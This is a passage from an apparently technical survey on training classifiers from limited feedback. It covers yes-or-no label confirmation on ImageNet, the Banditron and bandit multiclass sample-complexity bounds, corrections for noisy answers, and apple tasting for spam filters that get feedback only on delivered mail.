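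A bigger problem is that the three people in the timing test were right only 92.3% of the time, while the training experiments had no wrong answers. The researchers simulated the person by checking each guess against the collection's recorded label. On ImageNet, about 475,000 of the 977,000 guesses were correct. If people had misjudged 7.7% of both the correct and the wrong guesses, they would have accepted about 39,000 wrong ones, and about 8% of the confirmed labels would be false. They would also have rejected about 37,000 correct guesses, and training would then have pushed the network away from the right class. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 2.24-point gain would remain with these errors.

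Full labels contain mistakes too. In the 2010 timings, people got 12.7% of the full labels wrong and only 0.8% of the comparisons. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), trained annotators reviewed nearly 3,000 difficult ImageNet images that annotators had already relabelled once. They saw up to four proposed labels in random order, without knowing where each came from. For about half the images, they accepted the label from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, either alone or alongside the earlier label. This raised the model's measured accuracy on these images from 34% to 55%. Some of the change may come from the format, since people may accept a plausible label they would never have thought of themselves.

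### Better guesses and other uses of "no"

Later researchers trained on rejections more directly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *One-bit Active Query with Contrastive Pairs*, add −log(1 − p) to the loss, where p is the probability the network assigns to the rejected class. They apply this penalty only while p is at least 1/C, where C is the number of classes, so with 100 classes it stops once p falls below 1%. They also train the network to represent a rejected image differently from labelled images of the class it was mistaken for. Using feedback equal in bits to 10% of ImageNet's labels, their classifier beat earlier methods that used 30%, although the methods differed in more than the kind of label.

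Lee and colleagues use log p as the loss for rejected guesses instead of −log(1 − p), so training still reduces p. With −log(1 − p), the gradient on the rejected class's raw score is proportional to p, so it shrinks as the network learns. With log p, it is proportional to 1 − p, so it stays large even when p is small, and a mistaken rejection could do more damage.

They wanted to help a trained classifier cope with distribution shift, such as when photographs have noise, blur or fog. For every 64 images, the classifier gets yes-or-no answers on three guesses it is unsure about. It also trains on its own confident guesses for the rest. On one set of altered images, accuracy was 57.2% without adaptation, 58.9% with the yes-or-no answers alone, 82.6% with the confident guesses alone and 87.2% with both. As in the 2020 experiment, the answers helped most when combined with unlabelled images.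 The answers again came from recorded labels, but the researchers also tested the method with some answers flipped. It still did better than a rival method that relied on the wrongly answered images and made little use of the unlabelled ones.

The largest improvement came from starting with better networks. In their 2023 extension, Hu, Xie and colleagues began with a network that had already learned general visual features from unlabelled images. With the same ImageNet budget as before, it reached 76.37% accuracy, close to the 76.5% of a standard network trained on all 1.28 million labels. Most of this accuracy came from the pre-training, since a network with similar pre-training and full labels for 10% of the images reached 74.05%. Without special methods for choosing images, the yes-or-no answers added 1.49 points to that, less than the 2.24 they had added in 2020.

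The extension also removed the need for full labels on the images of interest. The researchers trained a network on labelled clip art from 345 classes, then had it guess the classes of about 121,000 photographs. This time the network could guess again after a rejection, so an image could get more than one answer. Its accuracy on the photographs rose from 54.5% to 83.70% after two rounds of answers, compared with 84.14% for a network trained on full labels for all of them. The answers contained 18% as many bits as those labels.

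### Asking a better question

If a rejected guess still leaves 99 possible classes, guessing one class at a time is slow. Hu, Lipton and colleagues instead start with yes-or-no questions about groups of classes, such as "Is this an animal?", and then narrow down to a single class. In simulations on CIFAR100, a fixed scheme that split the classes roughly in half each time needed 337,000 questions to label every image. That is 6.7 per image, close to the 6.64 bits in a full label. Choosing images and questions based on the classifier's current predictions reduced the total to 187,000, or 3.7 per image. The two best strategies tended to choose images that the classifier could already label with fairly high confidence. The classifier learned less from these images, but they took few questions to label. People must be familiar with the groups, because answering a question about 50 unrelated classes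 would be as hard as choosing the label.

People could also choose the better of two labels for an image. Yona, Moran and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Label Comparisons*, note that finding the best of k labels takes k − 1 comparisons if the winner of each goes on to the next. They show that a classifier can often be trained with fewer comparisons by asking only about pairs of classes that share a boundary, such as herons and egrets. A comparison gives less information than a "yes" to a correct guess, but it can show which of two wrong labels is closer.

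Even with only two classes, the best type of question depends on whether the aim is to minimize the number of questions or the time spent answering them. In the word experiment by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, simulated annotators could also pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label just that one. This took 468 rounds to reach 75% accuracy, more than twice as many as ranking. But a person needs only about 6.5 seconds per pick, so the total is about 51 minutes, compared with 55 for ranking and 95 for simple labels. The researchers estimate that ranking ten words at a time, at about 44 seconds per ranking, would be even more efficient.

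General-purpose models can now propose labels for most everyday images, so some labelling projects ask people for more than a yes or no, or ask them less often. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a tool for relabelling ImageNet that shows annotators model predictions next to a definition of each class. Annotators can choose among the predictions or mark that no ImageNet class fits. *Human-Corrected Labels Learning* (2025) proposes accepting a label automatically when several models agree, and asking a person to correct it only when the models disagree. People then don't have to confirm easy guesses, but no one checks the images that all the models mislabel in the same way.

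## The cost of hearing only "right" or "wrong"

The 2020 image classifier's wrong guesses did no harm, because they only went to the researchers for checking. But many services have to learn from guesses they have already shown to a customer. A music app suggests a song and the listener plays or skips it, which doesn't reveal what would have happened with a different song. *Efficient Bandit Algorithms for Online Multiclass Prediction* (Kakade, Shalev-Shwartz and Tewari, 2008) proposed the Banditron, an algorithm for this situation. It is a linear classifier, much weaker than a modern neural network, but it is simple enough to work through by hand, and most later theory on how much this limited feedback hinders learning uses the same setting.

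In each round of learning, the classifier receives an item's features, guesses one of K classes, and is told "right" or "wrong". If the guess is wrong, the classifier doesn't learn the correct class or get to guess again. The aim is to make as few wrong guesses as possible. Researchers call this kind of feedback "bandit feedback", after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a gambler sees what the chosen machine pays but not what the others would have paid.

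### How the Banditron works

The Banditron adapts the multiclass perceptron, an old algorithm that learns from full labels. The perceptron keeps one list of weights for each class and uses it to compute the class's score, a weighted sum of the item's list of features, x. It guesses the class with the highest score, here called the favoured class. It changes the weights only when the guess is wrong, adding x to those of the correct class and subtracting x from those of the favoured class.

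With right-or-wrong feedback, a wrong guess shows which class to lower but not which one to raise. The Banditron therefore sometimes guesses a class at random, which is a form of exploration: acting against the current best guess at times in order to obtain information. Each round has four steps:

1. Find the favoured class, ŷ.
2. Give every class r a probability, where γ is the exploration rate and the bracket is 1 for the favoured class and 0 for the others:

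$$P(r) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{1}[r=\hat{y}] + \frac{\gamma}{K}$$

3. Draw a class from these probabilities, guess it, and get the answer.
4. Subtract x from the favoured class's weights, whatever the answer. If the guess was right, also add x/P to the guessed class's weights, where P is the probability that class had of being guessed.

Suppose there are four classes (heron, egret, stork and crane) and γ is 0.2. The favoured class has a probability of 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85, and each of the others has 0.05. If the photograph shows an egret and the favoured class is heron, the round can go in four ways:

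| Guess | Probability | Answer | Change to heron's weights | Change to egret's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 0.85 | wrong | −x | none |
| Egret | 0.05 | right | −x | +20x |
| Stork | 0.05 | wrong | −x | none |
| Crane | 0.05 | wrong | −x | none |
| Average | | | −x | +x |

The algorithm guesses egret in one such round in 20, so it counts each of those correct guesses 20 times. On average, heron loses x and egret gains x, the same as in the perceptron's update.

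If the photograph does show a heron, the perceptron would change nothing. The Banditron guesses heron with probability 0.85 and then adds x/0.85 − x, or about 0.18x, to heron's weights. With probability 0.15 it guesses something else, gets "wrong", and subtracts x from heron's weights even though heron was correct. The two cases cancel out, because 0.85 × 0.176 = 0.15. In general, for a correct class y, the average change to the weights of class r is

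$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(i)\left(\frac{\mathbf{1}[i=y]\,\mathbf{1}[i=r]}{P(r)} - \mathbf{1}[r=\hat{y}]\right)x = \left(\mathbf{1}[r=y]-\mathbf{1}[r=\hat{y}]\right)x$$

The right-hand side is the perceptron's update. Dividing an observation by the probability of making it is called importance weighting. A pollster who reaches one in 20 members of a group does the same by counting each reply 20 times.

Importance weighting makes the average update correct, but individual updates vary widely. When the favoured class is wrong, the average squared length of the Banditron's update is 1 + K/γ times the squared length of x, which is 21 times in this example (K = 4, γ = 0.2). The perceptron's is 2 times. More exploration would make the updates steadier but would also lead to more wrong guesses. Even if its favoured class were always correct, the Banditron would guess wrongly in 15% of rounds at γ = 0.2.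 Lowering γ to 0.02 would reduce that to 1.5%, but a correct guess made while exploring would then get a weight of 200.

The Banditron also makes little use of rejections. When told its guess is wrong, it makes the same update whether it guessed stork or crane, and it keeps no record of which bird was ruled out. In the image-labelling experiment, by contrast, the whole advantage over full labels came from the rejected guesses.

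### The Banditron against the perceptron

Kakade and colleagues compared the perceptron and the Banditron on 673,768 Reuters news articles in four classes. The perceptron, trained with full labels, had an error rate of 5.3%, while the Banditron, with γ = 0.05, had 16.3%. With this setting, the Banditron guesses something other than its highest-scoring class in 3.75% of rounds, so deliberate exploration explains less than 4 points of the 11-point gap. The rest must come from worse weights. The researchers also chose the best γ after trying many values, which a live service couldn't do. However, the Banditron's error was still falling at about the same rate as the perceptron's when the articles ran out.

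The gap was smaller on a million artificial documents in nine classes, with 5% of the documents labeled wrongly. The perceptron ended with an error rate of 10% and the Banditron with 13%. On a version without wrong labels, which a linear classifier can sort perfectly, the perceptron's error rate after T rounds fell roughly as 1/T and the Banditron's roughly as 1/√T.

The theory predicts this difference. If some fixed set of weights separates the classes with a margin, the perceptron makes a limited number of mistakes however long it runs, while the Banditron's guarantee allows mistakes to grow in proportion to √T, where T is the number of rounds. If no weights separate the classes, one can compare each algorithm with the best fixed weights, using a smooth measure of those weights' errors. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a survey, bounds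 the extra mistakes at the order of √T for the perceptron and T^(2/3) for the Banditron. Over a million rounds, these bounds are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants.

Other researchers have since closed much of this gap. In *Efficient Online Bandit Multiclass Learning with Õ(√T) Regret*, Beygelzimer, Orabona and Zhang (2017) solved a problem open since 2009 by giving an efficient algorithm whose extra mistakes grow only as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. *Efficient Methods for Online Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2021) credits van der Hoeven (2020) with a faster algorithm, whose work per round is proportional to the number of features times the number of classes. For separable classes, *Bandit Multiclass Linear Classification* (2019) describes efficient algorithms that avoid the √T growth, though their guarantees worsen quickly as the margin between classes narrows.

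### The price when one rule is perfect

These results are about linear classifiers. A more general measure compares how many items a learner needs with each kind of feedback. Suppose the learner chooses among N rules, each of which assigns a class to every item. Its sample complexity is the number of items it needs to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose error rate is within ε of the best one's. The measure is the sample complexity with right-or-wrong feedback divided by the sample complexity with full labels. Only the quality of the final rule matters here, not wrong guesses during training.

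Right-or-wrong feedback requires the most extra examples when one of the rules is perfect. Suppose a classifier can already name every bird except one, which appears in one photograph in 1,000 and could be any of 100 species. With full labels, the classifier needs to see the bird only once, which takes about 1,000 photographs on average. With right-or-wrong answers, it has to try the species one at a time, which takes about 50 sightings on average, or 50,000 photographs.

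With K possible labels, learning from only "right" or "wrong" never takes much more than K times as many items as learning from full labels. A learner can always guess at random, and on average one guess in K is right and so reveals the full label. Daniely, Sabato, Ben-David and Shalev-Shwartz proved in 2011 that a factor of order K is sometimes unavoidable, as Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024) recount in *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification*.

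Some sets of rules take far fewer items to learn than others, and the 2011 bounds left a gap of about K between the most and the fewest items that a given set might need. *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Meng and colleagues, 2026) closed this gap, up to logarithmic factors, by showing that the number of items is proportional to B/ε, where B is the bandit DS dimension. B adds up, over a group of items, the number of other classes each item could still have when the learner knows the classes of the rest. If the rules disagree only on three photographs, which could independently show any of 2, 5 and 100 species respectively, B is 1 + 4 + 99 = 104. Multiplying the number of photographs by 100 species would give 300. With full labels, the corresponding quantity counts only the photographs, which gives 3.

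Their algorithm, ListCascade, improves on random guessing by shortening the list of candidates. It first guesses among all K classes and uses the right guesses to learn a rule that gives each item a list of about K/2 candidates. Then it guesses only from that list, which makes a right guess about twice as likely, and learns a rule that halves the list again. It repeats this until one candidate is left. With 64 classes, the chance of a right guess rises from 1/64 to 1/32, then to 1/16 in the next round.

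It can also be expensive to make failure less likely. With full labels, a smaller δ just adds about ln(1/δ)/ε items. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Bandit Multiclass PAC Learning*, showed that with right-or-wrong feedback, the cost of confidence can multiply the rest. In their example, every class consists of a group number and a 0 or 1, and the correct rule always uses the same group. A wrong guess that names group 3 says something about the rules in group 3 and nothing about the other groups, so the learner has to build up evidence against each group separately. With n groups, the number of items is proportional to

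$$\frac{n\,\min\{n,\ \ln(1/\delta)\} + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

With 100 groups, cutting the chance of failure from 5% to one in a million makes this about 4.6 times as large. The problem of one rare bird with 200 possible species has the same bandit DS dimension, but there the same change adds about 5%.

### The price when no rule is perfect

In most applications, every available rule makes some mistakes, which makes learning harder even with full labels. When one rule is perfect, the learner can reject any other after a single error, and the number of items it needs grows as 1/ε. When every rule makes errors, the learner has to estimate their error rates, and the number grows as 1/ε². For example, distinguishing two rates that differ by one percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 items.

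One might expect right-or-wrong feedback to multiply this number by K again, since random guessing gives K/ε². Erez and colleagues proved in 2024 that it doesn't have to. Their algorithm needs a number of items on the order of

$$\left(K^9 + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\log\frac{N}{\delta}$$

As ε gets smaller, the second term dominates. This term is the same as with full labels, so the number of examples needed with right-or-wrong feedback, divided by the number needed with full labels, tends to a constant that doesn't depend on K.

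The algorithm uses importance weighting to estimate every rule's accuracy from the same guesses. When a guess is right, each rule that would have guessed the same class gets a credit of 1/P, where P is the probability of that guess. A rule's average credit is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy. Under random guessing, P is always 1/K, so the estimates depend on a few credits of size K and are very noisy. With 100 classes, a rule that is right 80% of the time gets a credit of 100 on 0.8% of items and nothing on the rest. The aim is to guess so that large credits are rare for every rule at once.

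In the first phase, the learner guesses at random until it has enough right guesses to form a small set of fully labeled items. It then looks for the mixture of rules that gives the correct classes the highest probability, as measured by the log loss. When the loss is at its minimum, no rule can often be right on items where the mixture is unlikely to be right, because otherwise moving weight to that rule would lower the loss further. In the second phase, the learner guesses at random half the time and otherwise follows a rule drawn from the mixture. It then chooses the rule with the highest average credit. Erez and colleagues proved that the variance of a single credit is at most 3 for every rule, whatever the number of classes.

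This works because each item has one correct class. All the rules that are right about an item predict the same class, so a right guess gives information about all of them. Suppose there are 100 classes and two rules, each with half the weight in the mixture. When at least one rule is right, the learner guesses correctly with probability at least 0.25, and neither rule receives a credit above 4. In a general bandit problem, each choice can have its own reward. Two good rules could then predict different choices, and the learner would have to spread its guesses over up to K choices.

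The term K⁹ makes the 2024 guarantee almost useless in practice. With only 10 classes, K⁹ is a billion, which exceeds 1/ε² unless the error target ε is below about 0.00003. Random guessing has the better guarantee at any target above roughly 0.0001. The proof's constants are also so large that, with 10 classes, the first phase requires more than 10¹⁵ right guesses.

Erez and Koren reduced the term to K⁷ in 2025. Erez, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multiclass and Sparse Contextual Bandits*, then replaced it with K/ε and proved that no algorithm can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors. Here are the bounds without constants and logarithms, so only their relative sizes mean anything:

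| Classes | Error target ε | Full labels: 1/ε² | Random guessing: K/ε² | 2024: K⁹ + 1/ε² | 2026: K/ε + 1/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 billion | 11,000 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 10 billion | 100 billion | 11 billion | 10 billion |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10 million | 10²⁷ | 110,000 |

With K = 10 classes and a target of ε = 0.01, learning from right-or-wrong feedback now takes about 1.1 times as many examples as learning from full labels. With 1,000 classes it takes 11 times as many, because K/ε is larger than 1/ε² whenever K exceeds 1/ε. The increase is therefore small for a classifier with a few classes and a strict target, but still considerable for one with thousands of classes and a loose target.

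The 2026 paper's more practical algorithm keeps the two phases but finds its mixture differently. In the first phase, it draws one rule per round and raises the weights of all rules that agree with a right guess. The increase is smaller if the rules drawn so far already cover that answer, so the collection gradually gains rules that are right on different items. The algorithm updates each rule's weight separately, which is feasible for thousands of rules but not for all the settings of a neural network's weights. The 2024 algorithm avoids this by running an ordinary training routine on weighted examples, but it needs far more items.

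### When mistakes during learning count

Both two-phase algorithms make about half their second-phase guesses at random. That is fine if people are being paid to check guesses, but a music app that chose among 100 genres this way would make nearly half a million bad suggestions out of a million. For such services, the usual measure is regret, which is the number of mistakes the learner makes minus the number the best single rule would have made on the same items.

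In *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024) showed that the lowest achievable regret over T rounds is on the order of

$$\min\left\{\,N+\sqrt{T},\ \sqrt{K\,T\,\log N}\,\right\}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. With full labels, it is on the order of √(T log N). With 100 classes, a million rounds and 1,000 rules, the first option gives about 2,000 extra mistakes, on the same scale as full labels. With a million rules, the second option is better and gives about 37,000, against 3,700 with full labels. For large sets of rules, then, the price is √K, and it doesn't go away as T grows. The lower bound holds even if the items arrive at random, so the cause isn't an opponent who picks difficult ones. The learner has to keep exploring, and now each exploratory guess counts as a mistake when it is wrong.

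If the best rule makes few or no mistakes, the learner's total mistakes can stay limited however long it runs. Kakade and colleagues describe a simple method for the case where one rule is always right. The learner guesses the class that the most remaining rules predict and, if the answer is "wrong", discards every rule that predicted it. With K classes and N rules, each mistake removes at least 1/K of the remaining rules, so the learner makes at most K ln N mistakes. For 10 classes and 1,000 rules, that limit is 69. If the learner were told the correct class after each guess, each mistake would remove at least half the remaining rules, and the limit would be 9.

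Earlier researchers had shown that the worst-case increase in mistakes is of order K log K for learners that never randomise their guesses. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, proved that randomising reduces it to order K. They also showed that if the best rule disagrees with the feedback r times, and an opponent can choose each item after seeing the earlier guesses, the number of mistakes is on the order of K(log N/log K + r). Each disagreement can therefore add about K mistakes, because the learner may have to search through the classes again.

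### Broader questions and several correct answers

A yes-or-no question can cover several classes at once, like "Is this an animal?" in the image-labelling work. *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies learners that choose a set of classes and are told whether the correct class is in it. Its example is an infection that one of many bacteria may have caused. If a drug that kills several of them fails, the doctor can rule out all of those.

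The query dimension, D, extends the bandit DS dimension by replacing the count of alternatives with the number of questions needed to separate them. Learning requires at least on the order of D/ε items. The general method needs about D²/ε, leaving out logarithmic factors, but about D/ε is enough if the available questions can always split the candidates into two groups of similar size. It is not known whether the general method can be improved to match that.

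Some items also have several correct answers, such as a theorem with many proofs or a chess position with more than one winning move. The 2026 bounds of Erez and colleagues allow up to s correct classes per item, which changes 1/ε² to s/ε² and leaves K/ε unchanged. When an item has several correct answers, a verdict can even be more useful than an example of a correct answer.

*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives a case with three possible answers, where the learner doesn't know which rule determines the correct ones for each item. Under all but one of the possible rules, answer 1 is always correct, and so is either 2 or 3, depending on the item. Under the remaining rule, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. A learner that guesses 1 once and is told whether it was right knows which kind of rule applies, and can then give the same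 correct answer every time. A learner that instead sees examples from a teacher who never uses answer 1 can't tell whether 1 is safe, because the 2s and 3s in the examples fit both kinds of rule. If 1 is never correct, the learner can give either 2 or 3 every time, but if 1 is always correct, 2 and 3 are each wrong on some items, in a pattern that can be too complicated to learn.

More generally, if the set of answers is finite and the number of correct answers per item has a fixed limit, right-or-wrong feedback is enough to learn any set of rules that can be learned from complete lists of correct answers. It may take more items, since the guarantee has an extra factor of K. Examples of correct answers are sometimes not enough. Even when they are, the number of examples may have to grow as 1/ε² when items can have up to two correct answers, while complete lists or right-or-wrong feedback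 need only about 1/ε.

### When the answers are sometimes wrong

All of this assumes that "right" means right. Listeners press the wrong button, and automated accounts leave fake ratings. Agarwal and Manwani (2020), in *Learning Multiclass Classifier Under Noisy Bandit Feedback*, adapted the Banditron to answers that are sometimes flipped. Let ρ₀ be the miss rate (for wrong guesses) and ρ₁ the false-alarm rate (for right ones). The original algorithm counts "right" as 1 and "wrong" as 0. The new version uses

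$$h(\text{right}) = \frac{1-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}, \qquad h(\text{wrong}) = \frac{-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

and adds h·x/P to the guessed class's weights, whatever the answer. If both error rates are 10%, "right" counts as 1.125 and "wrong" as −0.125. A right guess then has an average value of 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and a wrong one has 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0, just as with accurate answers.

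Without the correction, the errors don't average out. When the favoured class is correct, the ordinary Banditron's weights should not change on average. But with 10% errors of both kinds, it subtracts an average of 0.1x from the correct class's weights and adds 0.1x to each of the others, so it keeps lowering the scores of classes it already gets right.

The correction makes the updates larger and more erratic, and the upper bound on mistakes grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁), where ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the two error rates. If both rates were 7.7%, the overall rate for the people who checked ImageNet guesses, this factor would be 1.18. It rises to 5 when both rates are 40%, and when both are 50% the answers carry no information.

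The error rates are usually unknown, so Agarwal and Manwani estimate them from the answers. They train a network to predict whether the answer will be "right", given the item and the guess. They assume that every class has at least one unmistakable example. The highest predicted chance of "right" for a guess of a given class should then be 1 − ρ₁, since ρ₁ is the rate at which correct guesses are mistakenly answered "wrong". For the same item, the predicted chance of "right" for a guess of any other class should be ρ₀.

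On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the estimates were good when both true rates were 15%, at 17.2% for misses and 14.7% for false alarms. When both true rates were 40%, the estimates were 40.3% for misses and 50.8% for false alarms. The overestimated false alarm rate has a large effect because the correction divides by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, which is 0.089 with the estimated rates instead of 0.2. Each "right" would then count as 6.7 instead of 3.

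The method also assumes that people make errors at the same rate on every item, but they are more likely to accept "heron" for an egret than for a sparrow. If they accept it for half of all egrets but almost never for other birds, a single average miss rate would correct too little for the egrets and too much for everything else.

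## Spam filters corrected only on the mail they let through

The Banditron receives feedback after every guess, but a spam filter usually receives it only for the mail it delivers, because users rarely check the spam folder. Users therefore correct the filter when it delivers spam, but seldom when it blocks legitimate mail. In this setting, called one-sided feedback, the learner receives the true label only for items it accepts.

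### How a filter gets stuck

Take a very simple filter that keeps a separate count for each kind of mail. If the user has seen n emails of one kind and s of them were spam, the filter puts the chance that the next one is spam at (s + 1)/(n + 2). It sends the email to the spam folder if this estimate is above 0.7. Now suppose that one in five emailed invoices is fake, but that the first two to arrive both happen to be fake:

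| Invoice | Truth | Estimate, one-sided feedback | Decision | Estimate, full labels | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spam | 0.50 | inbox | 0.50 | inbox |
| 2 | spam | 0.67 | inbox | 0.67 | inbox |
| 3 | good | 0.75 | spam folder | 0.75 | spam folder |
| 4 | good | 0.75 | spam folder | 0.60 | inbox |
| 5 | good | 0.75 | spam folder | 0.50 | inbox |
| 6 | good | 0.75 | spam folder | 0.43 | inbox |

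With full labels, a single genuine invoice is enough to correct the filter. With one-sided feedback, the estimate stays at 0.75 forever, because no further invoice reaches the inbox. User reports soon correct the opposite mistake, which is delivering a bad kind of mail. The chance that the first two invoices are both fake is 4%, so a filter handling 100 similar kinds of mail would get stuck on about four. Nobody reports a fake invoice that never arrives, so the user's reports would make the filter's record on invoices look perfect.

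The perceptron does even worse, because it changes its weights only after a mistake. Here it is corrected only when it lets spam through, and each correction moves the weights towards rejecting. Nothing moves them back, so the filter rejects more and more mail. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007), which tested several learners on problems of this type, reports that one-sided feedback can severely impair the perceptron.

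### Delivering some rejected mail at random

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) formalized this problem. A learner gets T apples one at a time and decides from each apple's appearance whether to taste it or throw it away. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. For a spam filter, tasting an apple corresponds to delivering an email.

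Their remedy starts with an ordinary learner that, given full labels, would make at most M misses and F false alarms however long it ran. The filter delivers everything this learner accepts. It also delivers each email the learner rejects with a small probability p, and it trains the learner on delivered mail only. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give a short proof of what this costs. The learner's own acceptances lead to at most M misses. Random delivery adds at most pT spam emails on average. Good mail that the learner wrongly rejects has a chance p of getting through each time, so it takes 1/p such emails on average to produce one correction. The last of them arrives safely and the other 1/p − 1 are lost. After F corrections, the learner has no false alarms left to make. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

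$$M + pT + F\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)$$

A higher p increases the second term and reduces the third. Their sum is smallest when p = √(F/T), which gives a total of at most M + 2√(FT). Here are the two terms for a million emails and F = 25:

| Share of rejected mail delivered | Extra spam delivered | Good emails lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 500 | 49,975 | 50,475 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 4,975 | 9,975 |
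| 5% | 50,000 | 475 | 50,475 |

If losing a good email is c times as bad as receiving a spam, the best rate becomes √(cF/T). With the earlier ratio of 19, this is about 2.2%. The filter then delivers up to 21,800 extra spam emails and loses about 1,120 good ones. If each lost email counts as 19 spam emails, the total is equivalent to 43,000 spam emails, compared with 99,500 at the 0.5% rate.

The remedy suits a large service better than a single inbox. With the same F, someone who receives 10,000 emails would need a rate of 5%, and the bound allows one mistake for every ten emails. A service that pools 100 million emails needs a rate of only 0.05%, and the bound allows one mistake per thousand. But at that rate, an average of 2,000 good emails of a wrongly rejected kind arrive before one gets through.

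The formula for p requires knowing F and T in advance. Helmbold and colleagues also had a self-adjusting version, which *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) describes and uses. It accepts an item it would otherwise reject with probability √((m + 1)/t), where t is the number of items tasted so far and m is the number of mistakes found. After 100 tastings, the rate is 10% with no mistakes and 20% with three. After 10,000 tastings with no mistakes, it is 1%.

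Brantley and colleagues faced a similar problem when labelling words in text. To reduce the need for expert labels, they used a crude automatic labeller and asked an expert only when a classifier predicted that the two would disagree. If the classifier wrongly predicted agreement, they didn't ask the expert, so the mistake stayed hidden. Random checks exposed some of these mistakes, and in tests with a simulated expert the method needed fewer expert labels than versions without the checks. The standard rate of checking was too low for the labeller's most common answers, where disagreements were rare, so the researchers raised it there.

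### Which rules can be learned

Random delivery increases mistakes from a fixed number to one that grows as √T. Whether a better method could avoid this depends on the set of rules that might be correct. Raman and colleagues showed that if one rule in the set is always right, the lowest achievable number of mistakes either stays constant, grows as √T, or grows in proportion to T. In the last case, the filter's error rate never approaches zero.

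Two sets of possible rules for mail from an unlimited number of senders show how one-sided feedback can hurt a filter. Under each rule in the first set, one sender is bad and all the others are good. The filter can deliver everything until the first spam arrives and then block that sender, making only one mistake. Under each rule in the second set, one sender is good and all the others are bad. With full labels, the filter can reject everything until it learns that it has rejected a good message, again making only one mistake. If it uses the same strategy but is corrected only on delivered mail, it never learns of the error and keeps rejecting the good sender's mail.

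In the second case, √T is unavoidable. An opponent could send a million emails in blocks of 1,000, each block from a new sender. If the filter has at least an even chance of delivering something from a block, the opponent makes that sender bad, and the filter makes at least half a mistake on average, or at least 500 over the 1,000 blocks. If the chance is less than even for some block, the opponent makes that sender the good one, and the filter loses at least 500 good emails on average from that block alone. The random-delivery method makes at most about 2,000 mistakes here, so it is within a small factor of the best possible.

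The general measure is the effective width, W. W − 1 is the smallest number of false alarms that a non-random learner with full labels can guarantee while also keeping a limit, A, on its misses. Putting these two numbers into the formula for random delivery gives

$$\text{expected mistakes} \le A + 2\sqrt{(W-1)\,T}$$

If W is 1, the number of mistakes stays constant. This covers every finite set of rules, because the filter can deliver any email that at least one surviving rule calls good, and each mistake then eliminates a rule. With a million rules, though, this method could make almost a million mistakes. If W is infinite, the set can't be learned from full labels either, so one-sided feedback slows learning but never makes a learnable set unlearnable.

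When every rule makes some mistakes, one-sided feedback costs surprisingly little. Raman and colleagues proved that the regret is at most

$$3\sqrt{L\,T\ln T}$$

where L, the Littlestone dimension, is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best non-random learner when it has full labels and one rule is perfect. The regret with full labels also grows as √(LT), so the two differ by at most a constant and a factor of √(ln T). Their algorithm keeps a weight for each rule, delivers a small share of all mail regardless, and uses importance weighting, as the Banditron does. With 1,000 rules and a million emails, that share is 0.19% and the regret is at most about 7,900.

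For sets with L = 1, such as the one with a single good sender, Raman and colleagues replaced the coin tosses with a tally. Whenever the filter rejects an email that a surviving rule classifies as good, it adds one to that rule's count. Once the count reaches √T, the filter delivers the next email that the rule classifies as good. For a million emails, this loses at most 1,000 good ones and makes at most 1,000 unnecessary deliveries. Raman and colleagues conjectured that non-random methods exist for every learnable set. According to *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026), Chase and Mehalel later found a gap of √(log T) between random and non-random learners in the general case. For a million emails, this is a factor of less than 4, ignoring constants.

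Devale and colleagues let the learner choose the order of the items. An email filter usually can't do this, but a company deciding which job applicants to interview can pick whom to see first and learn from each interview. Choosing the order can greatly reduce the number of mistakes. Suppose every email has a risk score and is spam if the score is above some unknown cut-off. An opponent who picks the emails can keep choosing scores close to where the cut-off might be, causing unlimited mistakes even if the filter learns the true label of every email. A filter that chooses the order can deliver emails in order of increasing score until one turns out to be spam, then reject the rest, making only one mistake.

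When the learner can choose the order of the items and one rule is perfect, the number of mistakes on n items follows one of four rates: it stays constant, grows no faster than log n, grows roughly as √n, or grows in proportion to n. A set of rules is learnable if its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of items that the rules can divide into good and bad in every possible way. Cut-off rules have a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off accepts the riskier of two emails and rejects the safer one. Choosing the order doesn't help much in finding a single good sender among many, where mistakes still grow roughly as √n.

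### Testing the mail the filter is unsure about

Random delivery at a fixed rate wastes most of its tests on obvious spam. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* found that this method may use more labels than a filter needs for strong performance, and that two other approaches can do significantly better. One is label-efficient learning, which in the version Brantley and colleagues describe collects a label with probability b/(b + z), where z is the learner's margin of confidence and b is a setting. With b = 1, an email on the boundary is always tested, and one with a margin of 99 is tested 1% of the time.

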